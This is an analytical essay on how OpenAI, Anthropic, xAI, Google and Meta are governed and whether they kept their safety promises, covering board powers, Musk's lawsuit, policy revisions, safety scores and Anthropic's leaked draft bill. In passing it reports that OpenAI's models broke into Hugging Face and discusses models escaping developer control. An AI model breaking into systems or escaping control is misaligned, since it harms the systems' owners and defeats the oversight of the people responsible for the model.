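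The episode shows less about safety than people often suppose. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal, concluded that it happened because trust between Altman and the board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The dispute still bears on safety, because a board can hardly supervise safety work if it cannot trust the chief executive's account of it. But nobody has yet seen a frontier developer's board try to stop a model release that the chief executive wanted. A board with clear evidence of danger, and an explanation ready for the staff, might have held out longer than this one.

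### The OpenAI Foundation since October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and a public campaign against it. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured, turning the nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation and the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

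The foundation's stake was only about a quarter of the company, but it appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. It also has a Safety and Security Committee, which is separate from the internal advisory group that the chief executive appoints. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The attorneys general made arrangements like these a condition of letting the restructuring go ahead. Delaware's conditions also include the following:

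- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair of the safety committee sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though the chair may observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms fix some of what went wrong in 2023. The veto over releases is explicit, and the committee's chair can hear what the company's directors are told. The rule to consider only the mission is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance several interests.

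At the time of the restructuring, however, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. To replace the company's board, those directors would have had to dismiss themselves. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who did not also serve on the company's board. Two directors can question or oppose a decision, but the rest can outvote them.

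There is no publicly known case of the committee halting a release against management's wishes. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 do not show that the committee could stop the company, because OpenAI chose to pause.

OpenAI also changed its mission description in the tax return that American nonprofits must make public. In its 2023 return, it wrote of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, which it filed after the restructuring, it gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

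The removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return is weaker evidence of a change in priorities than it looks. OpenAI's 2018 charter used almost the same short wording and went on to discuss safety at length. The tax return also doesn't set the directors' legal duties. Still, Delaware's condition directs them to the mission when they make decisions about safety, and a mission that mentions safety would give them clearer guidance. OpenAI also removed the phrase about financial return, and that edit more accurately reflects what changed, since the foundation now owns a large stake in a company that sells shares to investors.

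### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, provided much of its early funding and left its board in 2018. In 2024, after starting the rival developer xAI, he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose he had paid for. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and award damages. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the damages he sought at $150 billion, while SFist puts them at between $79 billion and $134 billion.

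Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late. He had three years to claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years to claim that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. Nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both periods had run out, according to The Free Press Journal. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises failed for the same reason.

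Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that the verdict form put the question about time limits first and told jurors to skip the rest if Musk had missed them. The verdict therefore doesn't support Musk's claim afterwards that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. It also doesn't support the claim by William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

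Parts of the case continue. Musk and xAI also accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals, and they have a false advertising claim. The judge has expressed doubts about the remaining claims because competition in AI is so fierce, but instead of dismissing them she asked for fuller arguments. OpenAI has countersued. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. Musk wanted a separate judgment so that he could appeal at once, but she had not issued one when Mondaq published its commentary, some time after 10 August.

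Time limits on lawsuits are a serious obstacle to enforcing a developer's founding purpose in court. OpenAI changed in stages over several years. Musk testified that he could not have sued over a theft before it happened, and that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known much sooner. When a developer changes gradually, there is little evidence to support an early lawsuit, and waiting for more may mean missing the deadline.

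Musk also failed to get an injunction to stop the restructuring in advance. The judge called his request "extraordinary and rarely granted", and Engadget reports that she was deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. The two attorneys general were the only outsiders who changed OpenAI's structure, and they did it by negotiating before the restructuring was complete.

### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

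Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks stronger than OpenAI's foundation in one respect, because its trustees are not also company directors. Trustees choose their own successors under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023. Four of the five seats are filled (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security.

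None of the four made a career in AI safety research. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That description is fair, though people from outside the field may find it easier to disagree with the founders.

The trust's power comes from one of five classes of shares that Anthropic sets out in its prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
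|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | Ordinary matters, up to 49.9% of the total vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the total vote, including the election of the other directors | No |
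| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The trust's majority on the board is only four to three, so losing one vote would leave it in the minority, and thezvi describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

The founders got their special share only recently. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Now the 50.1% stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could also give 98% of his or her shares to charity and keep a say over the controlling vote.

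The founders also have ordinary shares, which will give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Adding seven of these stakes to the 50.1% gives the founders a little over 61% of the vote on ordinary matters when they agree.

A majority of the seven founders directs the Class F share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority forms, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote.

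### Stopping a release at Anthropic

If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would not delay it, they could not veto the release. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees also could not dismiss Amodei themselves (NDTV Profit).

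They could, however, advise the directors they had elected and, if that failed, replace them. Four new directors who voted together could order a delay or appoint another chief executive. The founders could not use Class F to elect different people to the trust's seats. This would be a real check but a slow one, because removing directors, finding replacements and briefing them on a disputed model could take longer than the release itself.

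The trustees would also need to know that there was a problem. In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but a new model might not count as such an action. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee could be a good source of information, particularly since the trust appointed Narasimhan. However, it is not clear from the committee's name whether it can halt a release, whereas Delaware's conditions specify this for OpenAI's committee.

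If thezvi reads the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees could then overrule the trust together. Employees would do so through their Class E shares, which carry votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Anthropic had a similar override from the start. In 2023 it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Now, however, two groups inside the company seem to hold this power.

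thezvi reports that employees' votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. This probably gives the most influence to early and senior staff, who have the most shares to pledge. They may be unusually committed to Anthropic's mission, but they may also have worked with the founders for years and trust them more than they would trust an outsider, such as a retired central banker.

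OpenAI's employees had no such votes in 2023, but by threatening to leave they still forced out most of the directors who had dismissed Altman. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have a formal vote. The trust is therefore strongest when the staff agree with it or the founders are divided, and weakest when the whole company wants to go ahead. Unfortunately, a united company that has talked itself into a bad decision is one of the main dangers an outside trust should guard against.

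Outsiders have little chance of enforcing the purpose of Anthropic's trust in court. Lawyers who helped design the trust explained in 2023 that Anthropic could sue, as could shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but the public could not. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but it is not publicly known to have blocked a decision.

Anthropic's plan for the founders' departure is more favourable to the trust. Class F and Class E expire together, while Class T has no expiry date. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, a structure that companies once commonly used to resist hostile takeovers, as The Standard notes. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. He also thinks the founders' control will outlast the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If so, the trust would gain full power only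 after the decisions it was meant to supervise had been made.

### The defence of founder control

Anthropic says that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it would understandably want to protect them from shareholders. Investors who paid $83 for a share may want new models released quickly. Without Class F, they could fill three board seats, pass shareholder proposals and put steady pressure on the other directors. They bought the shares knowing of Anthropic's warning, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, that its structure may produce decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

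The founders' record also supports the argument. They left OpenAI together over its direction, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Power is less concentrated than at a company with one dominant founder, because Amodei needs at least three colleagues to agree with him. On the day of the listing he promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to the Hindustan Times. A chief executive whom shareholders cannot outvote is better placed to keep such a promise.

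Special voting shares are also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This should reassure investors, but it doesn't show whether founders protect the public.

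Protecting founders from investors helps the public only if the founders are more careful than the investors, and Meta's history is a reason to doubt that they will be. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the votes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders were asking for more caution, and Zuckerberg's control helped the company ignore them.

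Anthropic's founders have financial interests in the company, and the trustees have nothing comparable at stake. Amodei's remaining shares and options were worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. If he gives away 80% of that, he will still keep about $4 billion.

Anthropic faces commercial pressure from suppliers as well as shareholders. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A long delay to a model would make it harder to pay suppliers, and Class F offers no protection from this pressure because they expect payment whoever controls the votes.

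The defence also does not explain why the founders and employees should be able to overrule the trust. Founders may need a majority of ordinary votes to keep profit-minded shareholders from changing the mission, but the trustees earn nothing from a higher share price. Anthropic's answer, as far as it has given one, is that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A better answer is that the trustees choose their own successors and could become careless, hostile or wrong, with no one to correct them. That worry is reasonable, but the remedy gives the last word to the people the trust is supposed to check, so an investor or legislator should not describe Anthropic as controlled by an independent trust.

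Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from the usual requirement that independent directors handle board nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard. The trust exists to restrain management, but its power over the board has allowed a senior manager to help choose board candidates. The trust still makes the final choice for its own seats.

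### xAI, Google and Meta

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. The public probably lost little practical power, because the status had given it little, but the change removed a stated purpose against which others could judge the company. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Musk controls the vote.

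Google and Meta develop AI as ordinary for-profit companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Google DeepMind discussed a more independent legal structure with Google for years, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Directors at either company can stop a release or dismiss a chief executive, but controlling shareholders can replace those directors. Neither company claims that a separate body guards the public interest. Their structures are therefore weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but also less likely to mislead anyone.

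| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (SpaceX) | Google (Alphabet) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | Foundation directors choose their successors and appoint the company's board; the two boards overlap heavily | Trustees choose their successors and elect four of seven directors; the founders' share decides the other three | Musk controls the vote | Page and Brin control the vote | Zuckerberg controls the vote |
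| What can it veto? | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The trust can veto no release; it can replace directors, who can | No separate body; the board can intervene | No separate body; the board can intervene | No separate body; the board can intervene |
| What information must it get? | The committee's chair can observe the company's board | Notice of major changes to the business, under the 2023 terms | What the board requests from management | What the board requests from management | What the board requests from management |
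| Who can overrule or abolish it? | Foundation directors can change the committee, with notice to the attorneys general; staff and Microsoft forced a reversal in 2023 | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Musk can replace directors | Page and Brin together can replace directors | Zuckerberg can replace directors |
| Who can sue over its public purpose? | Attorneys general, for the charity; qualifying shareholders, for the company | Qualifying shareholders and, for the trust, Anthropic itself | Nobody; it has no such legal purpose | Nobody; it has no such legal purpose | Nobody; it has no such legal purpose |
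| Has it blocked anything? | The old board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days; the safety committee has no publicly known veto | No publicly known case | No publicly known case | No publicly known case | No publicly known case |

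## Comparing safety promises with what was done

Nobody outside the companies knows of a case in which a board or trust stopped a model release, so outsiders must judge developers largely by whether they kept their promises. This can be hard to check because developers often rewrite their policies, and a company accused of breaking a promise can sometimes point to a newer version that leaves it out.

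A useful record of one promise has five entries:

- the exact wording, with its date;
- every later change to the wording, also dated;
- the event that put the promise to the test, such as a model release;
- what the company did;
- how the company explained it.

Many disputes about whether a company broke a safety promise can be settled by checking whether it changed the promise before or after the test the promise applied to. A company that made the change beforehand has not broken the promise, though it may have let down people who relied on it. It has more to explain if it made the change afterwards or never mentioned it. The promise's wording should come from the policy itself, because news summaries tend to leave out qualifications.

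### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model at ASL-3 would be more dangerous, for instance because it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and would need stronger protection against theft and misuse.

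Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, but it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", a line quoted in the newsletter Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic needed the definition to tell when it had reached ASL-4.

Anthropic's safety policy was tested in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. The version of the policy in force at the time was eight days old, and according to Obsolete it did not publicly define ASL-4.

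An Anthropic spokesperson told the newsletter that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An October 2024 revision had redefined each level as a set of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Anthropic was partly right about the thresholds, but its 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to the next level. The 2025 policy did not include them. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but without the promised tests, outsiders had less to check that statement against.

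Anthropic says it changed the promise about seven months before the release that tested it. It therefore followed the policy in force in May 2025 but kept only part of its 2023 promise. The change was also easy to miss, because Anthropic's main version history did not flag it and readers had to open a linked PDF with the revisions marked. Obsolete added the PDF to its article only after publication.

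The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a real procedure, but it happens in private, and the people who relied on the old wording have no part in it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, noticed that Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the version dated 14 May 2025. The standard no longer required protection against the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by some insiders who already had access to systems that handle them. Anthropic published the new text, and it may be unrealistic to expect any company to be fully secure against its own engineers. But Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before first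 having to meet it, which makes this change more troubling than the one about ASL-4.

Anthropic also seems to have missed a deadline for its trust to appoint most of its directors. TIME had reported, citing the company's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Obsolete asked Anthropic about this but had not received an answer when it published its article.

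### Version 3 and the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in the policy. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic had promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Keeping that promise could have meant pausing while its rivals carried on, and version 3 of the policy ended the commitment to do so. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead began to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

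Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also argued that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to make rules, and that one company alone probably could not achieve some of the strongest protections.

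These reasons are serious, and the argument about competition may well be correct, but they are largely reasons for never having made the promise. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause alone matters only if competitors keep going. In February 2024, an AI safety researcher at a leading company predicted the outcome, telling Obsolete's writer that voluntary policies work for a while but that competition takes over as AI approaches human level. By the time Anthropic gave its reasons, it had received credit for the promise for more than two years.

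Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, told TIME that the change made sense in some ways. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The commitment is now closer to an intention, because it depends on how Anthropic's leaders judge both the company's lead and the risk. Under the old policy, someone could at least ask whether a model had crossed a line and whether the safeguards were ready.

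Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected to the policy from the start. In comments the institute has reproduced, she says that Anthropic always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as chatbot errors and fraud, and that it has now dropped a "veneer of safety" it used for marketing. In her view, even full compliance with the first version would have left much of the safety work undone.

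| Date | What Anthropic did | Effect on its promises |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Published the first RSP | Promised to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, and to hold back models without the required safeguards |
| October 2024 | Changed how the levels work | Replaced the promise to define the next level in advance, on Anthropic's account |
| 14 May 2025 | Revised the policy again | Excluded some insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
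| 22 May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Had thresholds for ASL-4 but not the promised warning-sign tests |
| 24 February 2026 | Brought version 3 into force | Ended the commitment to pause alone |

Anthropic was fairly open about version 3. It published the policy under a new version number, and Kaplan explained the change to a major magazine. But the company could still mislead people by taking credit for the old commitment. In September 2026, a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic defended itself by pointing to the policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That is City AM's description, and version 3 does still allow for delays. But a reader who remembered only the 2023 policy would have been more reassured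 than version 3 justified.

Anthropic has since slowed down without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which attacks him, reproduces the post. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but outsiders can't tell how long it would have lasted if a rival had been about to overtake the company.

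### Disputed promises at OpenAI, Google and xAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured would go to "superalignment", research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Less than a year later, the superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to getting the 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

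Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure. The wording of the promise makes it hard to say for certain whether OpenAI kept it. The four years run until July 2027, OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured, and it could count safety research by other teams. Still, if OpenAI had kept the promise, it could have said so by giving a single figure.

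In 2023 Google was one of the companies that promised the White House to report publicly on the abilities and limits of their significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the model card, a short account of the model and its testing, until 16 April. Obsolete called this first version light on details. Google said that it had tested the model and that the first release was only "experimental". But the public could already use it, and people deciding whether to rely on a new model need the safety information most in its first few weeks. Google therefore kept its promise late, unless "release" is read narrowly to exclude the experimental version.

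xAI missed a deadline that it had set itself. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not produce one until August.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards to stop the model acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes, and that the company had not put them in place. The allegation matters legally because California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework.

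OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that had both High cyber capability and the ability to act independently over long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that second ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and could have clarified before the release. No decision by California's attorney general, who enforces the law, is publicly known, so the allegation is unproven.

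### What comparative scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. The researchers used a detailed scoring sheet and gave credit only for behaviour that the companies had disclosed publicly.

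OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero might still guard its weights well without saying how. Some secrecy would be sensible, since the details could help a thief.

OpenAI's score also doesn't measure whether it kept its promise about computing power, because that promise was not one of the eight commitments. A developer can therefore score well while breaking a promise that the scoring doesn't cover.

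*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published in December 2025, measures openness more broadly. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, in areas such as training data, computing power, testing and how people use the finished model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, since the researchers added new indicators and companies they had not scored before.

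The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, tries to grade safety itself. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas and asked eight outside experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, got grades in the D range. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The experts could judge quality as well as whether a document existed, but this makes the grades depend more on who the experts were.

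Scores like these reward companies for publishing evidence of their safety practices. Suppose a study asks about 20 practices. One company follows 18 but has published evidence of only 8, and another follows 12 and has published evidence of them all. The first scores 40% and the second 60%, although the first follows six more practices. This bias can be useful, because it encourages companies to disclose what they do, and outsiders can't hold them to practices they can't see. But the most transparent company may not be the safest, and companies have an incentive to market transparency as safety.

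The scores also go out of date. Anthropic earned its C+ before it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so citing that grade as a verdict on the current policy gives the company credit for the old one.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a statement accusing the company of something close to safety-washing. CAIS is the San Francisco non-profit whose researchers led the 2024 benchmark study *Safetywashing*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long, and its signatories make four charges:

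- Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could escape human control, "yet races to build it first";
- it uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public;
- it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges";
- it has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

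The list of signatories is unusual, and Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that it includes AI safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open-source models and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement as Beff Jezos, both signed. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and a former prime minister of Nepal. The National counted at least 80 names at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* put the total at more than 1,000 within a week.

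Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said the signatories disagree on almost everything but recognise the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Given that disagreement, they are unlikely to all share one motive, and they probably want very different things from Anthropic. An accelerationist may dislike its calls for regulation, while a safety campaigner may think those calls don't go far enough, but both can sign a sentence about "self-serving regulation".

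There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic warns the public about AI that builds AI while presenting progress towards it to investors as a strength. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which Mint reports as a potential competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety quotes Anthropic as saying that its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position".

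Tegmark went further, telling The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about the technology in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. The prospectus is public, however, so this part of the contradiction was never hidden. A developer can also build quickly while wanting a rule that slows everyone down. Amodei's five principles for legislation, published on 30 November, include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This suggests he sincerely wants a limit, but he can hardly claim that Anthropic already keeps to one, apart from the six-week delay.

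Anthropic does not really dispute that it uses safety to compete. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised the company's "safety-first" culture on stage at Nasdaq hours before its shares began trading. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". Safety branding is misleading only if the safety behind it falls short, so the second charge depends on the other three.

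Anthropic gave little notice when it dropped its promise to define ASL-4, so the word "quietly" fits that change. It hardly fits version 3, which is CAIS's main example.

Critics can fairly raise other objections to the statement. As Exame points out, it is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Most of the best-known signatories are experts in fields other than AI, and some have worked for or with rivals. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks has advised it. These objections don't make the charges false, but the evidence behind the charges matters more than the signatories' prizes.

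The signatories also do not say what a safe AI company would look like, or whether one exists. A year earlier, Tegmark's own institute gave Anthropic the joint highest grade, but that was only a C+, so it is compatible with the signatories' judgement. thezvi likewise writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". But investors and customers choosing between developers need a comparison, and the statement contains a judgement on only one developer.

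Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment on the statement. In Nolan's article ten days later, the spokesperson defended the company in general terms but did not answer the charges one by one. The spokesperson's claim that "We remain true to our vision" would be hard to prove false.

### Testing the lobbying charge against Anthropic's draft bill

The charge of self-serving lobbying is easier to test than most, because a draft of a bill that Anthropic wanted was leaked. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe its main terms.

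The draft would require developers to test their most capable models, publish findings and have independent evaluators check them. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The government could then stop a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but not those on child safety or civil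 rights.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's version is much weaker and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

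| Provision | Anthropic's draft compared with the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Emergency power to stop a model | Weaker |
| Government power to write detailed rules | Much weaker |
| Standards for evaluators | Weaker; evaluators could certify themselves |
| Override of state law | Broader |
| Disclosure by developers | Stronger |
| Evaluators' access to information | Stronger |
| Continuing role for evaluators | Clearer |

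Most of the weaker provisions would place fewer demands on Anthropic. Bullock warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer developers the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The high threshold would also exclude serious incidents. As thezvi points out, it would not cover an event like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because nobody was killed and the damage was less than $1 billion.

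However, Anthropic had a defensible reason to limit the government's emergency powers. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit powers that a president could abuse against a company he dislikes. A court hearing would protect a developer from political revenge, but it would also delay action against a model already escaping its developer's control, the kind of emergency the bill is supposed to cover.

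Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post that thezvi reproduces. He said the draft set out ideas Anthropic had promoted for months, but not everything the company wanted. The thresholds came from California law. The draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, which even thezvi called a big improvement on earlier rules. Cimino agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be "so high that the power never gets used", and said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers shopping around for lenient evaluators.

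His defence of the override was weaker. Anthropic had long said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and in June it had written that states should otherwise "retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA. The draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress, so it is hard to call it very strong. Anthropic admitted that its wording on the override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stanciuc reports that this came after days of criticism. Without the leak, the public would have had no chance to object at that stage.

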